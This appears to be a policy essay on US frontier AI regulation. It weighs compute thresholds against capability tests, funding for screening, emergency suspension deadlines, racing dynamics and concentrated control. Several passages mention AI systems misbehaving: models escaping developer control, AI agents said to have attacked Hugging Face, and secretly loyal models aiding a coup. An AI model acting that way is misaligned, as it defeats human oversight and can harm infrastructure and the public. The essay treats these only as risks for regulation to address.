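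The White House has gone further and exempted American open-weight models from its voluntary review, according to the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar 2026). The review, completed in August 2026, covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. The exemption spares challengers a review, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

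Some advocates for smaller developers objected despite the exemption. More than 25 groups asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), officials had previewed the framework with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, who cannot prepare for rules they have not seen.

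### Making duties follow capability

The best reply is to base a developer's duties on what its model can do, regardless of the developer's size. If a model could carry out a serious cyberattack, even a developer with only 20 employees would have to protect the weights and show that its safeguards worked.

This requires a good test. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that experts have not agreed on how to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or to escape control. A test can also miss a danger nobody has thought of, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) prefers compute thresholds and would use tests to adjust them. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulation should not wait for everyone to agree on which properties of a model are dangerous, because one of its purposes is to find out. General benchmark scores are a poor substitute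 because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes, a model trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one field and mediocre in the rest.

Developers also should not decide for themselves whether the trigger applies. When New York City required audits of automated hiring tools in 2023, it let employers judge whether the law covered their software. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18.

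Lawmakers could combine a low compute threshold with a short public test. Anyone who trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁴ operations would have to send it to a government laboratory before release, and only developers whose models showed a dangerous ability would have further duties. The threshold would cover models like DeepSeek-V3 and exclude most small projects.

Public money should pay for this first test. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that startups unable to afford even a light audit might give up on launching a product. Much of the cost is in designing the test, which a laboratory can then use for every developer. AISI built a simulated company network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break through. One attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro. Staff time would cost far more, but screening 300 models a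 year at $100,000 each would cost $30 million. Anthropic expects to spend more than six times that each year on its partnership with Accenture.

If the first test found a danger, a small developer would need a full evaluation, and a common fund like the one suggested for IVOs could pay for it. The developer should still pay for its own security and safeguards, since otherwise taxpayers would be subsidising a dangerous product.

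The laboratory would also have to give models plenty of time to think when testing them, because a model that looks safe after reasoning for a minute may be dangerous after reasoning for a day. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that current compute-threshold laws impose no duties related to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers.

### Can review keep up with an emergency?

A model that escaped its developer's control could cause harm before a judge had read the government's court filings. This is a strong objection to the October Anthropic draft, which would let the developer proceed until a court ruled. The objection applies less to the FRONTIER Act, whose provisional orders would take effect as soon as the developer received them, even if officials had not finished a technical assessment. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary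 of Commerce within 72 hours.

Suspending a model before review can be worthwhile even when the chance of harm is small. Suppose a two-week suspension costs a startup $5 million, while leaving a dangerous model in use would cause $1 billion of damage. The suspension is worthwhile if the chance of that damage is more than one in 200. But an official could use the same calculation to suspend almost any powerful model, so the review has to follow quickly. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would also let the Secretary restrict only certain users, uses or means of access instead of suspending a model entirely, which might keep a startup in business during the dispute.

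The bill's 45-day limit on provisional orders, meant as a protection, could nevertheless let a dangerous model back into use. A developer could wait until the tenth day to request a hearing, and the Secretary could take 30 days to decide it. The Secretary could not issue a final order before that decision, which would leave five days to complete the full finding before the provisional order lapsed. If the Secretary missed the deadline, the model could return, and the ban on a second provisional order on the same facts would prevent a quick correction.

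Congress could fix this by letting a judge extend the provisional order for two weeks when the government shows good evidence of danger. Anthropic's June framework included a similar option, in which emergency measures would apply at once but end after a set period unless a court upheld them. Congress could also compensate small developers for mistaken suspensions, which would protect a challenger without slowing the order.

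### Expiry dates without a gap in protection

Congress has let safety laws lapse before, so it would be reckless to write an entire AI safety law to expire. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a gap can also open at the start if federal law preempts state laws before the federal rules work. Preemption should therefore begin only when the new federal duties take effect.

A review date can instead leave the safety duties in force. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its main air quality standards every five years. If the agency is late, the old standards continue to protect the public, and anyone harmed by the delay can ask a court to set a deadline. The agency has often been late, and environmental groups have repeatedly sued.

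An AI law could work the same way, letting excluded developers sue when a review is overdue. But the agency could finish its review and keep a rule that favours the leaders, so the preemption of state law should still expire.

### Would more competitors mean a harder race?

The theoretical case against encouraging competition goes back at least to *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). The paper models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) finds that spreading the same resources across more companies shifts them towards speed.

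*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants' unsafe choices varied with the state of the competition, and that neither the level of risk nor their personal attitude to risk explained them. This could be an argument against letting new companies enter, since they usually start behind, but it could also be an argument against rules that keep a challenger permanently just behind the leaders. The participants were not running AI companies, so the experiment is weak evidence for either conclusion.

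Having only two competitors does not guarantee caution. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two profit-seeking companies risk disaster once their technology gets ahead of safety research. When neither company is ahead of the other, both pause if their technology is only slightly past what safety research supports, but race if it is well past. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that liability, coordination and the value of reliable products can change how competition affects safety.

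Even a monopolist may spend too little on safety. Suppose a $10 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by half a percentage point. The precaution would be worth $50 million to society. But if the company would bear only $100 million of the loss, the precaution would be worth just $500,000 to the company, which would have no financial reason to pay for it, with or without rivals.

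The racing objection is strongest for companies at the frontier, where one more competitor could push all the others to move faster. It is much weaker for a company selling a cheaper version of last year's model. The waiting period Amodei proposed would address the frontier race directly if it applied to any company that moved beyond the current best models. Keeping challengers out would still let the existing leaders race each other.

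### A few secure companies or many?

Some researchers would keep the number of frontier developers small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that only developers who accept oversight be allowed to train potentially risky frontier models. Few companies can afford such training, so officials could watch each one closely. Spies would also have fewer places to steal a model from. If each developer had a 1 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 5 per cent with five developers and 39 per cent with fifty.

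That calculation assumes that all the companies are equally secure and that their weights are equally dangerous. Even a large company may not be able to control its AI agents, since the ones that attacked Hugging Face came from OpenAI. A government that depends on two or three suppliers for essential services may also find it hard to suspend any of them.

Concentrated control could be dangerous even if no model ever escaped. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people trying to seize power have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to help, but that advanced AI could do much of their work and would obey whoever controlled it. They worry that a small group could have exclusive access to the strongest models, or secretly train models to be loyal to it, and recommend giving several independent bodies access.

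Mark Zuckerberg made a milder version of this argument in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025). His company, Meta, had published the weights of many of its models. He wanted individuals to direct powerful AI for their own purposes, but wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. So the head of a leading open-weight developer accepted that the benefits of AI can be spread without publishing every model.

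Much of the disagreement eases if the number of developers is treated separately from the number of people who hold dangerous weights. A law could let any company build a frontier model if it met the same security standard as the leaders, and still stop all of them from publishing weights that would help someone make a biological weapon.

### A dangerous model just below the threshold

Suppose a startup trains a model with 9×10²⁵ operations and plans to publish the weights in a month. It has spent $300 million over three years and has almost no revenue. The startup has not noticed that its model can break into a power company's control systems if left to run for a few days.

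| | Fixed line at 10²⁶ | Capability trigger | Universal licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside test before release | None required | Free screening, then a full evaluation | Full review |
| If the test finds the danger | Nobody has to run one | The startup must fix the model or keep the weights private | The agency refuses the licence |
| If the test misses it | Not applicable | The startup publishes the weights | The startup publishes the weights |
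| Effect on a harmless startup | None | A short delay | A long delay and legal costs |

Under a fixed line like the FRONTIER Act's, the startup has no federal safety duties, and the Secretary could not issue an emergency order even if a researcher reported the danger. Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that every developer above 10²⁶ would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks, but the bill requires outside audits only of large developers. So even if the model were slightly above the line, the startup would write its own report and might miss the danger again. It could also misstate how much computing it used, since no existing regime has an independent technical way to check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

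A capability trigger would send the model to the public laboratory because it is well above the 10²⁴ filter. The laboratory would probably discover the ability if it gave the model enough time to think. The startup could then keep the weights private and offer the model through its own servers with safeguards. It would have to give up part of its business plan but could stay in the market. However, the test comes after training, so a thief could take the weights first. Basic security duties should therefore begin when a model crosses the filter, before anyone knows what it can do.

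A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes closest of any current bill to a universal licence, but it would require government testing before release only for developers above a compute threshold (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). A licence for everyone would stop the startup's model if the reviewers found the danger. But the reviewers would rely on much the same tests as the public laboratory, so they would often miss the same models. If 1,000 developers applied each year and the agency could review only 300, then 700 would still be waiting after the first year, most of them with harmless products.

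The licence would do better only if a model trained with less than 10²⁴ operations was dangerous. Lawmakers could cover much of that risk by letting officials order a test of any model when they have specific evidence of danger, and by extending emergency orders to models of every size. If no test can yet detect the danger, a lower compute threshold with compulsory safeguards is the safer choice. It would burden some harmless challengers, and public funding could only partly relieve that burden.
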